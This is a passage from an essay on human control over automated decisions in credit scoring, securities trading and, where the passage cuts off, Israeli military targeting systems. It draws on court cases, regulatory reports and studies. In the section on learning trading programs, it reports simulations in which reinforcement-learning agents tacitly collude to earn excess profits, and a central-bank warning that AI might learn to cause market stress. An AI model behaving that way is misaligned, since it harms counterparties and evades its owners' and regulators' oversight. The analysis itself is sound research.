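| 15% | 800 | Refuse | Refuse |

The bank now refuses 2,000 people it would have accepted a month earlier, including Anna, though their scores haven't changed. If the model is accurate, about 1,900 of them would have repaid. The committee has good commercial reasons to refuse them, because the average loan in that group used to earn €100 and would now lose €100.

Some employers may let a loan officer depart from the result, but in the American mortgage market she usually has no say in it. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, explain that loan officers there help applicants with the paperwork but do not make the final credit decision. An automated underwriting system gives a recommendation based on the rules of a government-backed mortgage programme. Lenders often add stricter conditions, known as overlays,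 so an applicant can pass the automated check and still be refused under a policy that the loan officer did not write.

Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, runs the largest of these systems, Desktop Underwriter. Rahman (2024), in *Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality*, studied what happened when the company changed its rules. Because borrower data had become unreliable in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, Fannie Mae had added undisclosed restrictions for some applicants. Only about half of the applications with debt payments above 45% of income got a positive recommendation. In July 2017 a software update removed the restrictions, and the rate rose to about that of other applicants.

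Lenders approved more mortgages as a result. Rahman estimates that in a county where every lender relied on Desktop Underwriter, the overall approval rate rose by five percentage points. He found no significant difference in two-year delinquency between the newly favoured loans and others, which suggests that the old rule had excluded people who would have repaid. A positive recommendation also signals that Fannie Mae will buy the loan, and approvals rose more where lenders depended on selling their mortgages. Approvals rose less in counties with more loan officers per applicant, so human staff seem to have made some difference.

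### The SCHUFA judgment

Europe's highest court considered who makes a credit decision in the case of a woman identified in court papers as OQ. A lender had refused her a loan after SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but claimed that the factors it had used and their weights were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information to companies, which made the decisions themselves.

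OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such a decision only if it needs it for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects her interests, or if she has explicitly consented. When the company relies on the contract or on her consent, she can at least put her side of the case, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. The CJEU treats the article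 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant, carry out or end a contract. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument. Had it succeeded, the agency could easily have avoided the prohibition by denying that it made any decision, and the bank by pointing to an employee who made one.

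The judges reasoned partly that the GDPR uses the word "decision" broadly enough to cover the calculation of a probability. They also relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low. If the score did not count as a decision, they added, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone. The agency would not owe her one because it had made no decision, and the bank could not give her one because it generally does not know how the agency arrived at the score.

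The CJEU in effect turned the difference between formal and real authority into a legal test. The bank had the formal right to refuse the loan, but the judges asked what normally determined the outcome. Their answer slightly overstates SCHUFA's role. A score is too low only in relation to a threshold, and SCHUFA says its customers make the lending decision. Near-total agreement between scores and refusals could mean that bank staff never look at anything else, or that the bank's managers have examined the scores and chosen to trust them. The Wiesbaden court's finding also includes no percentage and covers only low scores.

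The CJEU did not define "strongly", so a bank that combines the score with its own data, or gives its officers real freedom to decide, may fall outside the rule. A bank should not escape the rule just by having an employee confirm every refusal, but an applicant could not prove that this happens without records that only the bank has. The judges did not find that OQ's score was wrong or that anyone had to lend to her. They left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. That court had serious doubts, because the German statute regulated how companies use scores, not how agencies produce them.

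### A phone contract at €10 a month

An Austrian case then tested how much an applicant can find out. A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. The court's decision became final, but the agency told CK nothing more. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the decision, concluded that the agency had done enough, so CK had to sue again.

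The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her, including a score, showed that she had very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to afford €10 a month. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should get the data, the formula, her value on each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the year surrounding her assessment, so that she could check the information.

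In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that an applicant can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, and a company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK, the applicant in the case, how far a change in her data would have changed the result. If the credit agency really had shown her one result and sent the phone company another, it had to explain the difference.

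The CJEU also limited the use of trade secrecy. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret.

The explanation the judges suggested would be easy to give Anna. Without the missed payment, her estimated probability of default would have been 2.5%, and with more time in her job it would have been 3.2%. The bank would have approved her in either case. Both statements are true, but neither mentions the risk committee's new threshold, which is why the bank refused her this month but would have approved her last month. An agency can fully explain a score without mentioning the threshold, which the bank sets.

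### What American lenders must tell applicants

Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It may not merely say that she fell short of its internal standards or qualifying score. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender must disclose the actual reason even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repayment, and the commentary gives the age of her car as an example.

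Lenders can work out the reasons for a refusal from a scoring system in several ways. One method the commentary allows is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, then report the factors on which she fell furthest below that average. American lenders must still give reasons in 2026. An act of Congress imposes this duty, so a regulator can enforce it less vigorously but cannot repeal it.

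American law takes nearly the opposite position from the CJEU on who decides. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses an applicant because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied it. The lender must also tell the applicant, much as SCHUFA argued, that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it.

As a result, an applicant may learn what counted against her without learning who refused her. WCCB Charlotte's *The Secret Bias Hidden In Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* describes how Crystal Marie McDaniels lost a mortgage in August 2019, two days before she was due to sign. She was told it was because she worked as a contractor, not a full-time employee. It seemed to her that an algorithm had rejected the application and that "a person who could step in" had the choice to override it.

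### A refusal that nobody can explain

Harari expects people to come to distrust a financial system whose decisions they cannot explain. In a bank, that would mean a refusal that nobody could account for. Neither European case fits this description, because SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet claimed that their scoring methods were secret, not that they didn't understand them. OQ and CK could not find out how they had been scored, and the companies that turned them down probably could not have told them, but somebody knew. A court order can end that kind of secrecy, although CK still had no proper explanation more than five years after winning her case.

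Some newer models come closer to Harari's picture. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes Credit2B, an American company that scores business customers. Credit2B used a linear combination of hand-picked factors until 2017, when it switched to a neural network. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese lender whose model draws on more than 20,000 variables.

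Engineers can still change one of those variables, rerun the model and see whether the refusal becomes an approval, so they can usually find some explanation of the type the CJEU suggested. With 20,000 variables, however, many different changes might each have reversed the refusal, and the lender chooses which to report. An applicant could receive a true explanation and still not know why the model treats people like her as it does. Perhaps nobody at the lender knows either, and to that extent Harari is right.

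### What happens when people can change the score

To test whether human judgement adds anything to these models, Costello and colleagues ran an experiment with 428 firms that offer trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. All of the firms used Credit2B, whose neural network scores each customer from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit limit. On 30 November 2018, about half of the firms, chosen at random, got an on-screen slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit.

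Many staff had opinions about their customers that they had not been free to act on. Some employers required them to follow the recommendation strictly, while others allowed small departures or required a senior manager's approval. Most firms required a Credit2B report in the file before they approved credit. Moving the software company's slider changed the credit limit in the report itself, so an employee could meet this requirement while using judgement that her employer's rules had restricted.

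Firms with the slider departed further from the recommended limits but did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, and moved credit towards customers with lower scores. *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), the published version of the study, reports that these firms had larger falls in credit risk and larger rises in future orders than the control group. The 2019 version traces the improvement in risk to private companies without social media accounts, about which the model had little information. When several suppliers competed for a customer, staff with the slider accepted more risk and won more orders. The neural network predicted only whether customers would pay on time, so it could not balance risk against orders.

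This is good evidence that the model's recommendations left out something useful, but the experiment covers only three months of lending with the slider. Suppliers also know their customers in ways that a bank may not, because they visit them and see their orders. Costello disclosed that she sat on the scoring company's advisory board.

The Chinese lender's AI recommends whether to approve a loan and on what terms. A loan officer then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and decides. Chen and colleagues examined about 18,500 small-business loans that officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 60.9% of them, so these officers clearly do not just follow its recommendations. But this figure doesn't measure how often officers overrule the AI, because the sample excludes refused applications, and officers could have agreed with the AI on tens of thousands of those.

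The officers also offered more generous terms than the AI, lending about 162,000 yuan on average where it recommended 127,000, and charging 14.5% interest where it recommended 18.2%. Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers' decisions earned more than the AI's terms would have on 52% of the loans, but slightly less on average because a few loans went very badly. The comparison is rough because nobody can observe how a borrower would have behaved on the AI's terms. It also includes, in the AI's results, profits on loans that the AI had recommended refusing.

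Officers did better when they recorded information the model lacked, such as a son's willingness to help with the interest. They did worse when they knew the borrower personally, when they were behind their colleagues on approvals, and late on Fridays, when weekly targets were due.

Human judgement did less well in car lending. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complicated ones. The gap was also wider where the human underwriters' incentives were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

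The instructions loan officers receive may matter as much as their freedom to depart from the score. According to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University found in a field experiment that officers decided more accurately and more fairly when encouraged to question an AI's recommendation instead of accepting it automatically.

Fairness is another reason for a bank to restrict discretion. Lenders refused about 18% of Black mortgage applicants in the United States in 2018 and 2019, more than twice the rate for white applicants. Bhutta and colleagues found that differences in credit scores, debts and other risk factors explained all but about two percentage points of the gap. A well-known study of the early 1990s had found an unexplained gap of about eight points. Bhutta and colleagues credit better compliance with fair-lending law for the improvement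 and think even the two points overstate discrimination. They also note that automated underwriting can help reduce bias, though their study does not isolate its effect.

### Where the loan officer's power went

A loan officer who must follow a score has lost real authority, and an applicant has lost the chance to persuade her. Some of that authority has gone to the agency, which can make a refusal very likely by lowering a person's score but cannot make a bank lend to anyone. The agency has the most power when many lenders buy the same score, because a mistake then affects the applicant at each of them, whereas a loan officer's mistake affects only the people who come to her. In the slider experiment, a change to the scoring company's software was enough to give employees at some of its customers more room for their own judgement. The researchers picked those firms at random, and no firm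 in either group knew it was taking part in an experiment.

Management has kept more power than the SCHUFA judgment might suggest. A bank chooses which scores to buy, where to set the threshold and how far its officers may depart from it. The Chinese lender relied on loan officers until 2020, then used its AI to decide every application without them. When regulators capped interest rates, the AI could no longer offset high risk with a high rate, and it refused so many applicants that the business could not grow as planned. In mid-2023 management gave the final decision back to people. A year later it explicitly made the default rate on the loans they approved part of their performance reviews.

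Within three years, this company took back the decisions it had delegated, which Harari's Politburo could not do. It had to hire new loan officers, however, so different people make its decisions now than before 2021.

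## Trading programs and who controls a market

The Chinese lender took its loan decisions back from software within three years. Exchanges have stopped trading programs within seconds. This is the best evidence so far that people can regain control of programs that act too fast for them to supervise.

A trading program sends orders to buy or sell, following either rules a person wrote or patterns it learned from earlier trades. Nobody approves each order, because thousands may go out in a minute. People decide beforehand what the program may do, and they can stop it later. While it runs, it trades with other firms' programs, whose reactions its owner cannot control.

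### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

American shares were already falling that day, partly because of worries about Greece's finances. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), later told the Senate that the Dow Jones index was down about 3.9% at 2:42 p.m. and then lost another 573 points, or more than 5%, in five minutes (Schapiro, 2010). It had regained much of that by 3 p.m.

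The SEC investigated together with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. Their joint staff report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), traces the crash to one large order to sell E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It left the selling to a program set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

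The rule rests on the assumption that heavy trading means plenty of buyers. Suppose 10,000 contracts changed hands in the past minute, so the program sells 900. If other traders pass those contracts among themselves and volume rises to 20,000, the program sells 1,800 in the next minute, even though no new investors have arrived.

Something like this happened on 6 May. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly and rarely hold much for long. Once they had bought as much as they were willing to hold, they started selling too, often to each other. In 14 seconds before the market's low point, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The fund group completed its sale of 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. Within the previous year, it had taken a little over five hours to sell the same number,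 using some manual trading and programs that took price into account.

The table gives the times in the regulators' report with the preliminary index figures of the SEC (2010).

| Time (Eastern) | Event | S&P 500, fall from previous close |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | Ordinary bad day | 1.78% |
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling | |
| 2:40 | The decline steepens | 4.35% |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain; trading in the E-mini stops | |
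| 2:45:33 | Trading in the E-mini resumes | |
| 2:45–2:47 | The index reaches its low | 8.58% |
| 3:00 | Recovery under way | 4.90% |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the drop | |
| 4:00 | Shares close | 3.30% |

Software at the exchange imposed the five-second stop. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the E-mini fell 12.75 points in about half a second, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened from its usual 0.25 points to 6.5. That set off a function called Stop Logic, which pauses trading when a chain of automatic sell orders is about to push the price outside a fixed range. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could take place. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as it did every morning, and the price rose by more than 40 points.

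The pause at 2:45:28 was automatic, and nobody could have triggered it by hand in time. People at the exchange had exercised control beforehand, when they chose a range of six points and a pause of five seconds.

The pause covered only the futures. Some individual shares kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. After the close, the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body agreed to cancel those trades.

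Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, tested the common claim that high-frequency traders were to blame, using records of every E-mini transaction on 6 May and the three days before. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by trading volume and holdings, and classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. These 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 unless they had behaved quite differently from usual. Their trading was related to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the days before, and their share of volume fell from 34% to 29%.

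That clears them of starting the crash, but they may still have made it worse. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts as prices dropped sharply. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, reads the study as showing that they amplified the fall. Kirilenko and colleagues say only that the selling and the fall coincided, because traders' holdings and prices affect each other.

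CME Group (2010) disputed the regulators' account of the fund's role, objecting that the 75,000 contracts were a genuine hedge and made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. But the exchange had its own market to defend, and a small share of volume does not rule out feedback, since the program sold faster as volume rose. In April 2015 the US Justice Department charged a trader, Navinder Sarao, with 22 criminal counts. According to Encyclopedia.pub, he had placed thousands of E-mini orders that he planned to cancel, a trick known as spoofing. How much he contributed to the crash is still disputed.

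On any of these accounts, people had chosen every rule that mattered. The fund's staff picked a program with no price limit, and the trading firms decided how much their programs could hold. But no one had chosen the combined effect of these rules, and for 13 minutes people lost control of the price without any machine gaining it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all American share trading. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the sequence of events. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

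Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It contained a function called Power Peg, which used a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter elsewhere in the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

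In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new programme for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight's programmers wrote new code and reused the flag, or software setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician then copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no rule requiring it.

The first warnings came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began sending staff e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them.

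After the market opened, customers' orders with the reused flag reached the eighth server and started the old code, which had no working counter and kept sending out orders. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock and owing another $3.15 billion of stock that it had sold but did not own.

Senior staff noticed when the market opened that something was wrong, because positions were building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The limit was not connected to the router, so exceeding it did not stop any orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers searched for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers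 that had been working properly, which caused the old code to run on those servers too, and the losses grew faster.

Knight's staff were in almost exactly the position of Wiener's operator, who has a working switch but does not know when to use it. They had the authority to shut the router down at any moment, but they did not know what was wrong, and no one had told them to stop it first and look for the cause later. The router had no aims of its own, and the money went to whoever happened to be on the other side of its trades.

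The SEC had already adopted a rule against this, the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. The rule requires brokers to have checks that block orders which are erroneous or exceed a set amount of capital, and it requires the chief executive to certify every year that the checks comply. Knight's compliance staff listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but never asked what would happen if the router failed. In March 2012 the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, because of a drafting error he did not notice. This resembles Green's complaint about human oversight, since Knight had documented its controls but had little actual control.

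Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) said was its first enforcement action under the rule. By then the firm was no longer independent, having merged with a rival in July 2013.

### Brakes for a market

American regulators and exchanges built several brakes after 2010, and each works at a different point between a trader's program and the finished trade.

Circuit breakers stop trading in the whole market. The older ones did not trigger during the flash crash of 6 May 2010 because they required a larger fall. Since 2013, a drop of 7% in the S&P 500 before 3:25 p.m. stops all share trading for 15 minutes, a drop of 13% before that time does so again, and a drop of 20% closes the market for the day. In the flash crash the index fell 8.58% at about 2:45 p.m., so the same crash today would cause a halt.

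Price bands apply to a single share. Exchanges refuse trades outside a band around the share's average price over the past five minutes, typically 5% either way for a large company. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for at least five minutes. The bands should prevent trades at 60% below a normal price, like those of 2010.

A broker's pre-trade checks block bad orders before they reach an exchange. A kill switch cancels a firm's outstanding orders and stops it from sending more. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* recommends that other brokers have controls that halt a malfunctioning system without waiting for someone to diagnose the fault. European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch since January 2018.

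These brakes have had mixed results. On 24 August 2015 shares opened sharply lower, and the price bands caused 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, whose price should follow the value of the shares they hold. Because trading in some of those shares had also stopped, nobody could tell what the funds were worth, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings. The brakes worked as designed on individual securities, but their designers had not planned for hundreds of them going off together.

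In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in its first four trading days, and the regulator dropped it. Because the two thresholds were so close, investors had good reason to sell quickly after a pause, before the market closed and locked them in.

The American circuit breakers were seriously tested in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. Falling prices triggered the 7% halt on four days. Each time, trading resumed after 15 minutes and continued until the normal close. Prices kept falling for part of the month, but a circuit breaker is only meant to give people time to think and find buyers.

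On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order for $444 billion, according to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. The bank's controls automatically blocked $255 billion of the order. For the rest, they relied on the trader to read a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible. The trader dismissed it, and a program sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order.

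Markets are unusually easy to stop, for reasons that have little to do with the software. Orders have to pass through brokers and a small number of exchanges, which can refuse them. A trade is a promise to exchange money for shares, so for a short time the exchange can cancel it and leave both sides roughly where they started. Waiting 15 minutes to trade is an inconvenience, whereas a missile crew that waits that long may be killed. Trading losses are also visible immediately, unlike the money a bank loses by wrongly refusing a borrower. When Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, its managers could see that something was wrong, though not what it was.

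Even so, some traders lose out when control is taken back. When the exchanges cancelled trades made on 6 May 2010, those who had bought cheaply lost their bargains. In Knight's case, the exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight bore nearly all of the loss. The exchange and the regulator behind it hold control in such moments because they decide which trades stand.

### Programs that learn to hold back

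Knight's router and the fund's selling program followed fixed rules. A newer kind of program uses reinforcement learning. It tries different actions, records the profit from each and repeats the profitable ones more often. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market with several such programs and found that they learned to earn more than competition should allow. The programs did not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

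Their market extends a standard model published in 1985 by Albert Kyle, who also worked on the flash-crash study. In each round, a few speculators know what an asset is worth, while noise traders buy and sell at random. A market maker sees only the total of these orders and sets the price. If the speculators buy a lot, the price rises towards the true value and their profit per share shrinks.

A simplified example shows why speculators might hold back. Suppose two speculators, A and B, can buy an asset worth €12 more than its current price, and each share they buy raises the price by €1.

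| | A buys | B buys | Price rises by | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 | 4 | €8 | €16 | €16 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | €6 | €18 | €18 |
| A breaks ranks | 4.5 | 3 | €7.50 | €20.25 | €13.50 |

If both speculators hold back, each earns €2 more than under competition, and the people who sell to them get a worse price. The price also becomes less informative, because it moves only half of the way to the true value instead of two thirds. But each speculator can gain another €2.25 by no longer holding back while the other still does. That temptation normally breaks up a cartel unless defectors are punished. If A defects and B responds by competing for the next two rounds, A loses €4, which is more than it gained.

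B cannot see A's orders, only the price. B can tell a rise of €7.50 from one of €6 when noise traders move the price by a few cents, but not when they move it by €5, and then the threat is useless. Dou and colleagues prove that this type of collusion is impossible when there is too much random trading. It also fails when too few investors trade without regard to news, because speculators must then trade so cautiously that they can no longer tell from the price who deviated.

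The simulated traders know none of this theory. They use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning, in which the program keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation. After each round it updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *ρ* × best estimate for the next situation)

Here *α* is the weight on new experience and *ρ* is the weight on future profit. A situation consists of the last price, the last true value and the current true value. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, less often over time.

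In quiet markets, the programs learn a strategy that works much like the threat. At first, aggressive trading looks best because it is profitable against rivals acting at random. Once all the programs trade aggressively, profits fall, and so do their estimates of what aggressive trading earns. Occasional random trials then show that cautious trading earns more after a round in which the price moved only modestly. After a large price move, aggressive trading still has the higher estimate, so all the programs switch to it for a while. Nobody wrote a punishment into the software, but a program that trades aggressively while the others are cautious causes a large price move, and its profits fall when the others respond by trading aggressively.

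In noisy markets the programs also end up trading cautiously, here because of a flaw in how they learn. For example, a program might correctly estimate that aggressive trading earns 20 and cautious trading earns 18, with *α* at 0.1 and future rounds ignored. If noise traders happen to buy at the same time, the price shoots up and the program loses 20. Its new estimate for aggressive trading is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−20), which is 16. That is below 18, so the program stops trading aggressively and rarely gets the results that would correct the estimate. If it had been lucky and earned 60, the estimate would have risen to 24. The program would then have kept trading aggressively, and later results would have brought the estimate back towards 20. Because only the underestimates persist, every program eventually trades too cautiously, and they all profit as a result.

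Dou and colleagues call the punishment pattern "artificial intelligence" and the learning flaw "artificial stupidity". More random trading weakens collusion based on punishment but strengthens collusion caused by the flaw, and both are stronger when there are fewer speculators. Stronger collusion of either kind makes the market less liquid and leaves prices further from true values.

### Whether real programs do this

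These results come from a computer simulation in which the speculators knew the asset's exact value and used a simple learning method. The working paper had not been peer-reviewed when it appeared, though Dou and colleagues reported in July 2025 that the *American Economic Review* had invited them to revise it.

The columnist Aaron Brown attacked the word "collusion" in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025). He pointed out that to collude is to agree in secret, and that the researchers themselves deny any agreement or intent. He has a point about the timid programs, and Dou and colleagues concede that earlier researchers might not count those as colluding. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026), which studies programs that learn how to carry out large trades, counts behaviour as collusion only if the programs punish deviation. To test for this, an experimenter forces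 one program to deviate and watches whether the others retaliate. But the investors on the other side of the trades get the worse price whether or not the behaviour counts as collusion.

A more damaging objection is that collusion may depend on the people who set the programs up. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) examines programs that set prices for goods and also use Q-learning. When each designer chose the learning settings that were best for their own firm, prices ended up close to competitive levels. High prices required the designers to coordinate their settings. If that holds for trading too, the power lies with the designers, and regulators can look for an ordinary conspiracy. Dou and colleagues found collusion across a wide range of settings, but that doesn't show what would happen if rival firms chose their settings to compete with each other.

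Most other simulations have a similar weakness. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that they nearly always give every firm the same algorithm and include only two firms, although collusion is harder to sustain among more. The same paper describes the evidence that algorithms raise prices in practice as now substantial. That evidence comes from ordinary goods. Assad and colleagues, for example, studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations shared a local market, margins rose only after both had apparently adopted pricing software. I know of no equivalent for shares or futures, where researchers can rarely see the true value that a speculator acted on.

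If trading programs did learn to hold back, the firms that own them would have little reason to object, because their managers would be getting the profit they asked for. The managers would have lost real authority over how the firm trades, but in Aghion and Tirole's terms the interests of principal and agent would be almost perfectly aligned, and the harm would fall on outsiders. Circuit breakers would not help, because they respond to large price moves and prices would be moving less than they should. Competition law would not help either, because, as Dou and colleagues explain, it focuses on communication or shared intent.

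This is closer to Harari's forecast about finance than either crash was, because it could go unnoticed. But people have uncovered quiet collusion in markets before. In 1994 the economists Christie and Schultz found in price records that Nasdaq dealers hardly ever quoted certain fractions of a dollar for many leading shares, which kept the dealers' margins wide. Investigations and new rules followed. Investigators could question the dealers and listen to recordings of their calls. With learning programs, a regulator would instead have to obtain the software and run the experiment with forced rule-breaking.

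### The same model at many firms

Trading programs at different firms can act together without collusion if the firms bought the same program. Suppose ten firms each run a program that has a 5% chance of misreading a piece of news and selling. If the programs err independently, the chance that five or more sell by mistake at once is about 1 in 16,000. If all ten firms rent the same model and give it the same information, the chance that all of them sell by mistake is 1 in 20. Each firm sees a 5% error rate in both cases, so only somebody who can see all ten would spot the danger.

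The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. It also said that a program might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators and central banks from the largest economies, again examined the financial industry's reliance on a few suppliers of AI models, chips and cloud computing. It found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring this reliance and lacked good data.

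None of these bodies has shown that a shared AI model caused a market crash. In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found that exchange-traded funds run by AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while a typical actively managed share fund took more than a year. The IMF also found that the AI funds traded even more during the turmoil of March 2020. These findings are consistent with programs selling together, but the evidence is indirect and the funds are a tiny part of the market.

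Shared models would also shift control towards the supplier. In Park's experiment, it was hard to get the commercial models to change their default answer, so instructions from customers who want to differ from one another may have little effect. A supplier that updates its model could change many firms' trading on the same day, without placing an order or holding a trading licence.

### Agents that trade on their own

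Trading firms keep their methods secret, so it is hard to tell how far AI now trades without human approval. Dou and colleagues mention that leading hedge funds are increasingly adopting AI for trading, and that the SEC has approved an order type at the Nasdaq exchange that uses reinforcement learning. Nasdaq's program only adjusts how long certain orders must wait before they can trade, and the investor still decides what to buy.

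In a survey published by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in November 2024, British financial firms reported that only 2% of their uses of AI made decisions fully autonomously. That figure is nearly two years old and covers all uses, from fraud detection to customer service. Since then, software agents built on large language models have begun to search for, negotiate over and pay for goods with little human involvement, according to Aldridge, and nothing technical prevents their owners from giving them a brokerage account.

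Whether someone approves each order is a poor measure of control. Nobody approved the individual orders of the fund's program in 2010 or Knight's router in 2012, and neither used AI in today's sense. An AI agent's order to buy shares on an American exchange has to pass the same broker's checks and price bands as an order from either of those systems would now. Those limits would catch an agent that tried to sell 75,000 contracts at any price or repeated an order a million times. But if a thousand agents rented the same model and it misread a headline, each could sell a modest amount within the price bands, and the limits would not catch them.

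## Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems and who chooses the targets

The Israeli army has used two programs to help find targets in Gaza. Gospel, or *Habsora* in Hebrew, suggests buildings, and Lavender suggests people. The main dispute about them is how much checking the army's officers did. Any checking has to happen before an air strike, because an army can't reverse a strike the way an exchange can cancel a mistaken trade hours later.

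The critics' case rests mainly on two investigations by +972 Magazine, which publishes Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its sister publication Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, from November 2023, describes Gospel and draws on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’*, from April 2024, draws on six intelligence officers who had served in the war. Neither article names these sources, so readers cannot check what posts they held or what they saw. +972 also openly opposes Israel's occupation. The Guardian ran the Lavender story too, but its report is not independent because +972 had shared the officers' accounts with it, as Fortune (2024) noted.

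### From phone records to an air strike

In 2019 the army set up a division of several hundred people to find targets faster with AI. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that its machine had produced 100 new targets a day during the fighting of 2021. Before that, he said, the army sometimes found 50 a year in Gaza. One member of the division told +972 Magazine that the staff worked through a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth, and felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. Gospel's suggestions included the homes of suspected militants. A former officer said that a person looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it.

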